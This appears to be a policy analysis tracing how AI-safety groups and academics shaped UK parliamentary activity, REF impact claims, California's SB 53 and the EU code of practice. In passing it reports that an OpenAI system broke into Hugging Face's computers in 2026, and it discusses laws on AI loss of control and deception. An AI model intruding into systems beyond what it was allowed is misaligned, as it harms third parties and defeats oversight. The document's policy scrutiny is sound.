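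### From speeches to a bill

ControlAI has also influenced legislative text. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, drafted an amendment to a cyber security bill with input from ControlAI and proposed it in March 2026. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The House had not considered it by 3 June, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, a legal commentary, reports that the government has since rejected the idea of such a "kill switch".

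On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system able to cause serious damage to national security by making the authorities ineffective. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, and this one has none. Stan reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back the bill and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

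The letter is better evidence of commitment than the original statement, because its signatories backed a specific ban that the government opposes. Drafting the bill is also a clear case of instrumental use, like the consumer education bill a fellow wrote in Senator Kelly's office. The outsiders' wording reached Parliament and Congress, but neither bill had become law.

### What else changed opinion

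Several things besides ControlAI could have made parliamentarians more worried about AI. García Martínez herself points to sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. The head of MI5 gave his warning in October 2025, and the government's AI Security Institute published findings on loss of control that December. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July 2026, and the Anthropic researcher resigned in September.

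The number of supporters seems to have hardly grown between early May and late July, although "more than 125" may be a rounded figure. The bill and the letter both followed the summer's incidents. It is plausible that the incidents gave members a reason to act, and that ControlAI had a list of sympathetic members and a draft bill ready when they did. If so, the briefings mattered, but they would have achieved less in a year with fewer incidents.

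Influence on the executive is harder to trace. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of lawmakers that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wants the G20 to agree on guardrails. His warning is close to ControlAI's description of the problem, and ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office. But it did so before Burnham took over, and he attributed the view to the AI Security Institute. The simplest explanation is that he listened to the government's own scientists.

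Ministers also hear far more from industry than from ControlAI. According to the forum assessment, ministers held at least 530 meetings with the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. In the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. The meeting counts aren't directly comparable, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, who are easier to meet. Backbenchers also have less power, so ControlAI can win many signatures and still have little effect on the people who decide government policy.

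ControlAI says that it wrote to all lawmakers. With almost no extra effort, it could have tested its influence by contacting them in random order and later searching the official record to see whether the members it approached first spoke about superintelligence more often than those it had not yet contacted.

### To ask or to inform

University groups, Princeton's and Stanford's among them, usually stop before the request. Are they wasting the chance that a meeting gives them?

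Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian told García Martínez that he could go home fully aware of the problem and still not know what to do about it. A request gives someone like him something to do, and if he answers publicly, his colleagues can follow more easily. García Martínez argues that research by itself seldom reaches politicians, because their staff have no time to look for technical papers. A university that only informs may leave members worried but inactive, and it will have no signatures to show whether anyone was listening.

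Part of the case for informing policymakers is that even people who disagree can use the information. In the moratorium debate, Lord Stevenson thanked a research centre at Glasgow University for its advice, and the University of Glasgow (2026) later recorded that he had drawn on Philip Schlesinger's work on digital regulation. The centre studies the regulation of creative industries, not AI safety. Stevenson used its work to ask whether Britain's existing regulators could cope with more advanced AI, and the minister answered him on that point. He opposed suppressing superintelligence, so he was unlikely to take his arguments from a group that wants to ban it.

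Credibility may also matter. The advocate and the college lobbyists in the American trials had no detectable effect, though that evidence is weak. ControlAI's record shows that advocates can win public support, but without a control group, it is unclear whether a professor with the same slides would have won less.

Advocates also depend on academics who are not obviously campaigning. ControlAI's briefing opens with a list of scientists because parliamentarians trust them more than they trust a policy adviser. If every AI researcher ended a talk by asking for signatures, that list might be less persuasive. Hinton and Bengio now campaign openly and their names still impress politicians, so famous scientists may lose little credibility by campaigning. A lecturer whom nobody in Parliament has heard of would probably lose more.

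A university group could end a briefing by giving members a few practical options that a sceptic could use as easily as a supporter, such as putting a written question to a minister, suggesting a witness to a committee, or asking for a comparison of two bills. It could offer to help with whichever the member chose, then count the requests it received, as Crowley's team did in its pilot.

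## Universities' own accounts of their influence

British universities have a reason to record their influence, because some of their public funding depends on showing that their research has had effects outside academia. Expert panels judge those effects in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment that the UK's higher education funding bodies ran in 2014 and 2021 and plan to run again in 2029. In 2021 Oxford and Cambridge submitted accounts of three centres that work on the risks of AI.

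### How the REF grades impact

A university describes each example of its influence in an impact case study of about five pages. The template has room for roughly 100 words of summary, 500 on the research and 750 on the impact, plus up to six publications and up to ten sources that support the claims. The publications must merit at least two stars on the REF's four-star scale. The University of Exeter's *Impact evidence taxonomy*, a guide for its staff, says the research must have made a "distinct and material contribution" to the impact, and warns that very few pieces of evidence show impact on their own.

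The supporting sources can be public documents or testimonials from people who used the research. REF 2021's *Guide for testimonies* tells those people that auditors may review the evidence, and the University of Greenwich's *REF3* adds that the REF team holds it securely for that purpose. The panel grades the university's account on reach (how widely the effect spread) and significance (how much difference it made). An audit could catch an invented letter but would be unlikely to reveal that a university had asked six officials for letters and quoted only the most favourable one.

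Impact made up a quarter of each department's overall result in 2021, and the funding bodies use the results to share out about £2 billion a year. In England only work in the top two grades earns money, so a university that modestly describes a small effect may get nothing for it. It also can't leave a case study out without penalty, because each missing one receives the lowest grade, "unclassified", according to *Everything you need to know about the final REF2021 guidance on impact*, a summary by the training company Fast Track Impact.

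The funding bodies publish the share of a department's impact work that earned each grade, but not the grade of each case study. Unless all the case studies from one department got the same grade, outsiders can't tell which grade each one got.

### Three case studies from two universities

The universities submitted all three accounts to the philosophy panel. The University of Oxford's *AI* covers the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, about how humans could keep control of machines much cleverer than themselves. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight* covers the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), which opened in 2016 with a £10 million grant and studies AI's dangers and opportunities. The third covers CSER, also at Cambridge, which reported more than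 35 expert workshops.

The table's last column shows the furthest step the cited source supports in the chain from attendance to changes in what AI developers do.

| Centre | Change claimed | What the researchers did | Source offered | Furthest step supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | The public understands AI risk differently | Bostrom's book, talks and interviews | Viewing figures, readers' posts | Changed views, among some readers |
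| FHI | A Commons committee recommended a commission on AI | A researcher testified | The committee's report | Public action |
| FHI | A Lords committee recommended more AI doctorates and checks on misuse in grant applications | Bostrom testified and FHI sent written evidence | The committee's report | Public action, with no clear link to FHI |
| FHI | A parliamentary group on AI recommended an international outlook | Allan Dafoe gave his views | The group's report, which quotes him | Public action |
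| FHI | The Bank of England, Google DeepMind and others developed ethical AI policies | Talks and a seminar | Event pages and media | Attendance |
| FHI | OpenAI adopted advice on making AI claims checkable | Helped to write a report | OpenAI's statement | A developer's promise |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy funded AI safety | Bostrom's book and other research | The funder's essays and an email | Changed views, at a foundation |
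| LCFI | A new government advisory body covered AI | Written evidence, roundtables, talks with civil servants | An official's testimonial | Advice shaped the body's work |
| LCFI | The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, adopted its ideas | Commissioned research | The funder's testimonial | Changed strategy, outside government |
| LCFI | Singapore developed a framework for AI governance | Events with a government foresight unit | A statement from the prime minister's office | Learning |
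| LCFI | A UN summit discussed trust in AI | Led one of four tracks | The summit's web page | Attendance |
| LCFI | OpenAI's charter warned against competitive races | A workshop and publications | The charter | A developer's promise, with no clear link to LCFI |
| CSER | MPs and peers formed a group for future generations | Proposed it and ran its secretariat for a year | The group's coordinator | Public action |
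| CSER | A peer drafted a Future Generations Bill | Advised on the drafting | The peer's testimonial | Public action |
| CSER | The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI reflected its advice | Two submissions and discussions | A copy of the advice | Contact |
| CSER | Finland's government commissioned a report on existential risk | Research that inspired it | A professor's testimonial | Public action |
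| CSER | OpenAI delayed publishing some results | Helped to write a report | A testimonial from an AI industry coalition | A developer's behaviour |

(CSER also credits the economist Partha Dasgupta with influencing a papal encyclical, but that was about climate change.)

None of these claims concerns a binding rule, though two come close, one involving a draft bill and the other the remit of an advisory body. Three others concern changes OpenAI made to its own policies or practices, rather than government action. Such changes may matter more to a safety group than a committee's recommendation, though a company can drop a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient.

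Several claims go further than their sources. Oxford reports that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* "has reached over 7,000,000 people", but the figures it gives are for views of his TED talk, about 4.8 million on one website and 2.2 million on another, and some people will have watched it twice. In the summary of LCFI's case study, Cambridge claims contributions to AI strategies published by the US government and the European Union, but the rest of the document doesn't mention those strategies, and none of its twelve sources is about them.

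The University of Cambridge says CSER had "significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper, but the only evidence it cites is a copy of the advice sent to the Commission. The copy doesn't show that the advice persuaded anyone. A reader could compare it with the White Paper, but Cambridge doesn't point to a passage that the Commission changed.

The claims about OpenAI have a different weakness, which is that they may credit universities with the influence of people who worked elsewhere. CSER says that OpenAI held back some results in early 2019 in line with the recommendations of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that CSER and FHI wrote with others. Those others included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI at the time, so OpenAI may have been following its own staff's advice. Oxford similarly credits FHI researchers "led by Miles Brundage"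 with contributing to OpenAI's 2020 report on checkable claims, but its own staff list shows that Brundage left Oxford in August 2018, about twenty months before the report came out. Other FHI members did help write it.

CSER's best evidence of influence on politicians comes from Lord Bird, who led the campaign for the Future Generations Bill. He confirmed that without CSER's work his campaign would not have started and the draft bill would not exist. Few politicians say so directly that something would not have happened without a group's work, although they may be generous to people who have helped them. Wales had already passed a law on the well-being of future generations in 2015, before CSER's paper, so a peer who wanted a British version had a model that did not depend on that paper. The coordinator of the parliamentary group for future generations made an equally strong statement, but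 worked for the secretariat that CSER had hosted.

### One recommendation, two claimants

Oxford and Cambridge both claim credit for a recommendation the Commons Science and Technology Committee made in October 2016, so the claim is worth testing. The committee recommended "a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence", based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would establish principles for developing AI and advise the government on any regulation that might be needed to limit its progress.

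Oxford attributes this to testimony that FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt gave on 24 March 2016, but the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) shows he testified on 24 May. The error is minor, but it suggests that nobody checked the claim very closely.

The committee's report names FHI in paragraph 65, where the MPs quote Cotton-Barratt on Britain's intellectual leadership in the subject and refer to a written submission from FHI, CSER and two other organisations. The submission proposed a commission like Baroness Warnock's, which examined the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. So the committee took the idea of a commission partly from this submission, not from the testimony that Oxford cites.

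Cambridge's version is harder to defend. The university cites the same paragraph to claim that the committee "agreed with Price's suggestion of a governance body", but the paragraph mentions neither Huw Price, LCFI's academic director, nor LCFI itself. In May, Cotton-Barratt told the MPs that LCFI "will involve" people from four universities, so it had barely begun. Price had also co-founded CSER and may have helped to write the joint submission, but in that case the credit belongs to CSER. The committee did name CSER, but CSER's own case study doesn't mention the recommendation.

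There are at least three other explanations for the recommendation:

- Nesta, an innovation charity, had proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission in February 2016. Its model was the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a permanent body, whereas Warnock's was a single inquiry. The committee wanted a standing commission, which is closer to Nesta's idea. The MPs mention Nesta's proposal in the sentence after FHI's.
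- The committee had recommended a similar body itself. Computing's *Council of Data Ethics to be established at Alan Turing Institute* reports that the MPs proposed the council in February 2016 and that the government agreed on 26 April, four weeks before Cotton-Barratt appeared. They wanted the AI commission to sit in the same institute and coordinate with the council.
- Other people made the same comparison. Nick Jennings, of the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, praised the Warnock model to the committee in the session before Cotton-Barratt's. A campaign group, Future Advocacy, also suggested it in writing.

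FHI's submission probably helped, because the committee cited it just before recommending the commission. But a permanent commission is closer to what Nesta proposed than to what FHI submitted, and its location matches the committee's own earlier plan. The committee might well have made much the same recommendation without FHI's submission.

The Lords claim is weaker still. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* lists Bostrom on a panel with the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge. Hall had just co-written a government review that called for at least 200 more AI doctorates, so the recommendation to fund more of them more likely came from her than from Bostrom. It is also an odd achievement for a safety institute to claim, since more AI doctorates could speed up the technology as easily as make it safer. The recommendation that grant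 applicants should show how others might misuse their work is much closer to FHI's research, but Oxford doesn't quote any of Bostrom's evidence to connect him to it.

### From a commission to a government centre

The government never set up the commission. In November 2017 it announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body on data and AI. LCFI calls its influence on CDEI its biggest impact on British policy, and it has much better evidence for this claim. Cora Govett, a deputy director in the department responsible for CDEI, wrote that Stephen Cave, LCFI's executive director, had "heavily shaped CDEI's early programme of work". She also described roundtables and a discussion paper that his team contributed to.

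This is instrumental use, and the account of it comes from the official who led the work. Her statement supports the claim that LCFI helped design the new centre, but it is weaker evidence that without LCFI the centre would not have existed or would not have covered AI.

Other organisations have also claimed a part in creating the centre. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) attributed the centre partly to a recommendation that the Royal Society and the British Academy had made and the foundation had supported. The British Academy's *Response to Prime Minister's speech on national centre for ethical oversight* (2018) said the government's plans reflected the two academies' calls for such a body. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS responds to consultation regarding new data ethics centre* said the society had also campaigned for a data ethics council.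 LCFI acknowledges that it was one of many organisations lobbying for this kind of body.

Bournemouth University's *REF Week* explains that, under the REF's rules, different universities may submit the same impact if each shows that its research made a distinct contribution. This is fair, because policies usually have several causes, but nobody can then measure the total influence of AI safety research by adding up case studies. Oxford and Cambridge both list *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so a simple total would count that report twice.

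### Counting citations

Counting how often policy documents cite a group's research seems more objective, since the group doesn't choose which citations to include. Overton, the best-known database for this, collects documents that governments, parliaments, international organisations and think tanks publish online, and uses software to identify the research those documents cite. Overton reports that analysts used its data to study how the 2021 case studies related to the government's economic and industrial strategies.

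*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* should do well in a count of policy citations. CSER lists citations in a House of Lords report (footnote 9) and in a paper from a programme led by two US government agencies (footnote 3). Notes so early in a document usually support background rather than recommendations, but a count would not distinguish them from a whole chapter based on the work they cite.

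A citation count would miss much of the best evidence in the case studies. The Commons committee cited FHI and CSER's joint submission, but matching software could easily overlook it because it is not a journal article. Cave's roundtables with civil servants would be counted only if someone wrote up the results and cited his research. The same is true of private briefings, phone calls, and ideas so familiar that officials no longer remember where they came from.

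Coverage is also uneven, because a database can only include online documents that its software can read, which favours governments that publish a lot. Think-tank papers can inflate the count. If an advocacy group cites a safety centre's research in ten of its own reports, that may show only that the research is circulating among people who already agree.

Democrats and Republicans cite little of the same research, which suggests that even a citation in a government paper may be tactical. To find out whether research shaped a recommendation, an investigator would have to compare drafts. If the recommendation was in the first draft and the citation appeared only in the third, the research probably had little influence on it.

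### Are these accounts worth having?

The case studies are valuable mainly because they preserve evidence nobody else would collect. A university that ran a workshop in 2018 got a statement about it from Singapore's prime minister's office, which probably wouldn't have replied to an outsider. Civil servants rarely say publicly who helped them, but Govett's testimonial names a person, a period and a piece of work. Outsiders can also find mistakes in specific claims, such as the one about paragraph 65, more easily than in a general statement that a university "engages with policymakers".

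Oxford also cites a September 2016 essay in which the head of Open Philanthropy explained that *Superintelligence* was among the things that had changed his mind about AI risk. He wrote it four years before the university collected its sources, so he was not writing to support Oxford's account. The essay is perhaps the most convincing evidence of changed views in any of the three documents, though he was a funder rather than a policymaker.

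The main reason to distrust these accounts is that the university writes them, chooses who provides testimonials, and gets money if the panel is impressed. Most of the testimonials are unpublished, so readers see only the sentences the university quotes.

A less obvious problem is that universities don't report their failures. Suppose a centre makes 40 recommendations to governments over six years, and three of them later appear in official documents. Its case study will describe only those three. A reader can't tell how many recommendations the centre made, or whether three of any 40 sensible ideas would have appeared in official documents anyway.

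The national analysis has the same limitation. In *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies*, Stevenson, Grant and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 6,000 case studies and concluded that British universities had significantly affected society and the economy. This may be true, but universities chose every case study because it was a success. The analysis is more useful as a description of those successes, which covered 79 topics, one of them ethics and artificial intelligence, and followed no single path from research to impact. Stevenson and colleagues think it would be hard to devise a balanced set of measures for them all.

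They also found that an average of about ten years passed between the start of the research and the end of the impact. By that standard, the three AI accounts were written early. LCFI was about four years old when it wrote its own, and all three end before ChatGPT's release. Their modest results may understate what the research eventually achieved. The next round could show more influence, but it will be harder to attribute to the universities because many other people have since begun advising governments on AI.

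REF 2029 (2025) plans to keep the structure of the 2021 template, so universities will again have nowhere to report advice that governments ignored. A centre could keep a public list of all its recommendations, with the date of each and the official body it went to. CSER could start with the arms control and auditing proposals in its evidence to the House of Lords. After a few years, anyone could check how many recommendations had appeared in official documents and whether someone else had suggested them first. The list might embarrass the centre, but it would make its claims of success much easier to believe.

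### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI closed in 2024 despite the impressive claims made about its influence. According to FHI, the philosophy faculty stopped it from recruiting in 2020, while Oxford was collecting evidence of its influence for the philosophy panel. Open Philanthropy's email of support is dated October 2020.

FHI's closure doesn't show that its claims of impact were false or that the university disbelieved them. FHI blamed its relations with the faculty, not a poor record or a lack of willing donors, though the faculty might describe the dispute differently. CSER and LCFI made similar claims and survived, so there is no obvious link between claimed impact and survival across the three cases.

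The REF also gives a university little reason to keep an influential institute open. REF money goes to the university, not to the institute. Sheffield Hallam University's *REF2021 guidance documents for impact case studies* (2019) quotes the rule that panels assess the impact of a department's research, not of individuals, so a university can claim credit for the work of people who have left. Oxford did this with Brundage, and could in principle also claim the later effects of FHI's research, even though nobody works there any more.

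Closing an institute breaks up the group that officials know to call, but some of its members may keep working with government elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), became a separate non-profit before FHI closed, and one of the AI fellows who went to Congress in 2023 came from the Centre.

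## California's AI law and the EU code of practice, traced back to academic advice

California's 2025 law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks) have left enough of a record to test whether academics shaped them. Universities choose the evidence for their own impact case studies, but a legislature publishes its drafts and committee papers regardless of whom they favour. Officials had asked academics for help with both the law and the code.

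### How process tracing works

Process tracing tests competing explanations of how a rule came about by comparing what each predicts about documents and dates. If a report by professors shaped a law, the relevant text should appear in the bill only after the advice, and the drafters should refer to the advice. If companies shaped it, clauses they disliked should shrink or disappear after they objected.

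Evidence helps to decide between rival explanations only if it is more likely under one than another. Suppose an investigator thinks a report is as likely as not to have shaped a bill, then finds that the bill's author cites it. The author might cite it 90 per cent of the time if it had shaped the bill, and 80 per cent of the time if it hadn't, because an author who needs a governor's signature has reason to cite the governor's own experts anyway. The citation then raises the probability only from 50 to 53 per cent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)).

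An unusual phrase copied from the report would be much better evidence. If such a phrase would appear in 20 per cent of bills the report had shaped and 1 per cent of bills it hadn't, finding one would raise the probability that the report shaped this bill to 95 per cent. Not finding one would lower it only to 45 per cent, since drafters often reword the ideas they take. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real bills.

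### From a veto to an expert group

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions before training them, keep the ability to shut them down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three people to advise him on what to do instead. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed the bill. None of the three led an AI safety centre, though the 24 reviewers of their draft included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Yoshua Bengio.

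The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, governments collect incident reports, and the law protect employees who raise concerns. It summed up this approach as "trust but verify" and said it was not arguing for or against any particular bill.

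The group received more than 60 comments between the two versions. Academia, business and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. The final report put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, discussed whistleblowers who are not employees, and strengthened its criticism of rules based only on how much computing power a developer used. But the group summarised the comments without naming the commenters, so outsiders can't tell whose comment led to which change.

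### How SB 53 changed

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, already had a new bill, SB 53, under way. It began as a smaller measure to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The state Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, ten weeks after the draft report. On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added most of the bill's other provisions.

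| Provision | In SB 1047? | SB 53 before the final report | The report's advice | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 when Newsom signed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Yes, with duties to prevent harm | No | Disclose risks and what developers do about them | Developers publish a safety protocol | The largest developers publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Results of safety tests | Yes | No | Disclose tests done before release, including outsiders' tests | Developers publish the results | The largest developers publish summaries |
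| Incident reporting | Yes | No | Developers must report, users may | To the Attorney General within 15 days; the public may report | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; the public may report; fewer events count |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on safety risks |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | Encourage assessment by outsiders and protect them legally | Every year from 2030 | No |
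| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | Yes |

(The July column includes changes that an Assembly committee made on 16 July.)

The whistleblower protections and CalCompute were both in SB 1047, and neither came from the final report. Wiener had announced the protections in February, before even the draft was out, and the group treated public funding for AI research as outside its task.

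The timing of the transparency and incident-reporting provisions is consistent with the report having influenced them. The Assembly added both after the Senate's vote in May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), which summarises bills for senators. The drafters also credited the report. Wiener said in a statement that the bill draws on its recommendations, and the Secure AI Project, one of three advocacy organisations that promoted SB 53 as its sponsors, matched four of the bill's provisions to passages in the report.

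These acknowledgements are weaker evidence than they seem, for the reason in the invented example. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's last bill for lack of evidence, so Wiener had every reason to present the next one as the work of Newsom's experts. That would be at least partly a tactical use of the report. The timing also suggests this. The draft report had contained the main ideas since March, and Wiener could have used them then if he had needed only the ideas, but he did not put them into the bill until the governor's group had finished.

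A less conspicuous passage is better evidence of the report's influence. The report advised officials setting a threshold for regulation to consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how easily anyone can measure the relevant quantity, and whether outsiders can check the answer, which it called "external verifiability". The July bill told the Attorney General to weigh the same three criteria in the same order: how early a developer could tell, how complex the question was, and the "external verifiability" of the answer. A politician would have little reason to include that list to impress a governor, so this is a clear case of instrumental use.

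Newsom or his staff seems to have read the report too. According to the report, California could provide a "blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders". The governor's signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, refers to "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders".

The law also departs from the report. The report named five areas where developers should disclose more, and the law covers three of them (safety practices, security and testing before release). It doesn't require developers to disclose where they get their data or how people use the finished models, although the report described use as the area where companies were least open. The report also supported legal protection for independent researchers who test models without a company's permission, which the law doesn't provide.

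### What the companies removed

On 16 July, before the bill was narrowed, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the audits and a duty to report any life-threatening incident to the authorities within 24 hours. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee approved the bill unanimously despite the industry's objections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described its amendments as "additional recommendations" from the expert report, though the report had supported outside assessment in general and had not asked for a yearly audit.

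By September legislators had removed the audits from the bill. The second bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists 13 changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies send the state confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments instead of publishing the assessments. The Attorney General lost the power to change which developers the law covers, and the Department of Technology can now only recommend such changes to the legislature. This made the passage that most clearly came from the report much weaker.

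Few process-tracing studies find such a direct statement of cause from the people who made the changes. Opponents of the bill included the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress, but the AI company Anthropic supported it.

Some of the cuts fit both explanations. The July bill counted loss of control over a model as an incident if it damaged property, but the final law counts it only if someone is hurt or killed. Companies wanted a narrower definition, and the academics had also advised starting with a narrow one so that serious reports would not get lost among trivial ones. Under the final law, a developer whose system broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in 2026, could argue that it did not have to report the break-in as a loss of control. It might still have to report if the system had deceived the developer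 or caused catastrophic damage.

The revenue threshold is easier to attribute. The report cautioned against using a company's general size to decide whether the law covers it, because small firms can build dangerous models, but it allowed an exception to protect start-ups. The committee set a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue for that purpose, and legislators then raised it to $500 million. A firm with $400 million in annual revenue is hardly a start-up, so the increase looks like a concession to opponents.

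### Three other explanations

The earlier bill, SB 1047, is the strongest alternative to the report as the source of the law's ideas, since it has a "yes" in every row of the table. Wiener could have written most of SB 53 by removing the duties to prevent harm from his old bill. The report's narrower contribution was a reason to keep the disclosure rules and drop the rest, plus details such as letting the public, as well as developers, report incidents.

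Some of the content may also have come from companies. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies" voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. According to the report, legislators in New York and Illinois were also considering bills on published safety protocols and yearly audits, so Wiener could have copied those bills without California's experts.

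Federal politics may also explain the timing. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Industry Insider's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits* describes the expert report's release during that dispute. The US Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and Wiener expanded his bill a week later. He may have been waiting for the report, the vote, or both. Federal pressure explains less about the bill's content, though a late clause lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead of its own.

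So the report probably helped determine what Wiener added between May and July, and the companies determined much of what legislators removed between July and September. These changes also made the bill more contentious. The state Senate had passed the small version with no votes against it, but LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final vote of 29 to 8.

Only Newsom and his staff are in a position to know whether he would have signed SB 53 without the report. His veto message for SB 1047 complained that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings. Both complaints also apply to SB 53, which he signed on 29 September (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Perhaps the report satisfied his other complaint, that SB 1047 lacked an empirical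 basis, or perhaps he signed because the new bill no longer contained the provisions companies objected to most.

### Who wrote the EU code

In the EU, academics wrote the code of practice themselves. The AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models but describes those duties only briefly, and it provides for the code to spell out how developers can meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show some other way that it complies with the Act.

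The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to lead four working groups. Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against risk, and Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on risk assessment. Their vice-chairs included researchers from Oxford and Cambridge. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, revising each one after participants sent written comments and discussed it in online meetings. They published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

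The academics who chaired the drafting of the EU code wrote its text themselves, so there is no need to infer their influence from a shared phrase, as there was in California. How freely they wrote is uncertain. The AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. Any competent group of chairs would have written chapters on those subjects, so these chairs' own influence would show only in the details.

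The first draft of the code included large-scale discrimination in the list of risks that every developer of such models must assess. The third draft made assessing discrimination optional and kept four compulsory risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the Act protested. The final code kept the four but also required developers to look for other serious risks, including those to fundamental rights.

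Companies wanted fewer obligations, which would explain the shorter list. But several of the chairs had worked on catastrophic risk for years and might have chosen the same four risks without any lobbying. The Act itself could also explain the choice, because it ties these duties to dangers that come from a model's advanced capabilities, and discrimination doesn't require those. Any of the three could have led to the same edit, so the drafts alone can't distinguish between them.

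Outside evaluation is a better test because the companies and the safety researchers wanted different things. Large developers objected to compulsory independent evaluation. The final code still requires it, but excuses a developer whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or who searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The chairs therefore kept a weaker requirement, whereas California's legislators deleted theirs. One possible reason is that the chairs didn't need anybody's vote, though they did need companies to sign, which gave the companies some power over the text.

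### The complaint about privileged access

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor corporate lobbying, complained that the developers had privileged access to the chairs. The developers had their own workshops with the people writing the code. Most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings, where they could type questions and vote for each other's.

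The Commission had announced these workshops openly when the process began, and justified them by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers. The Act partly supports this view, because it says the AI Office may invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process".

This is a reasonable answer to a charge of secrecy but a poor one to a charge of imbalance. The chairs did need to know whether a test was feasible, and developers know that best. But a civil society group that believes a test is feasible can't contradict a company's account it didn't hear. With full minutes of the workshops, an investigator could check whether a clause was weakened just after a company complained about it. The Assembly committee's list of changes makes a similar check possible in California.

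The complaint also affects how to interpret the claim that academics wrote the code. A professor who drafts a rule after meeting privately with the companies it will bind may pass on the companies' advice as well as giving independent advice.

### The two sets of rules in late 2026

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary of incident reports, with names removed, until 2027, so for now the public can't tell how many incidents developers have reported. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on which developers the law should cover are due by 1 January 2027. Deirdre Mulligan, who reviewed the 2025 draft, also co-wrote the September 2026 report advising the department on the law, so the same academic circle still has a formal role in the process.

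The main threat to California's law is still that Congress could override it. Lima-Strong (2025) raised this possibility in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* when Newsom signed the law, and in 2026 congressional staff were still working on bills that could override such state rules.

The European Commission approved the code in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The AI Act duties that the code covers took effect the same month, and the Act as passed allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

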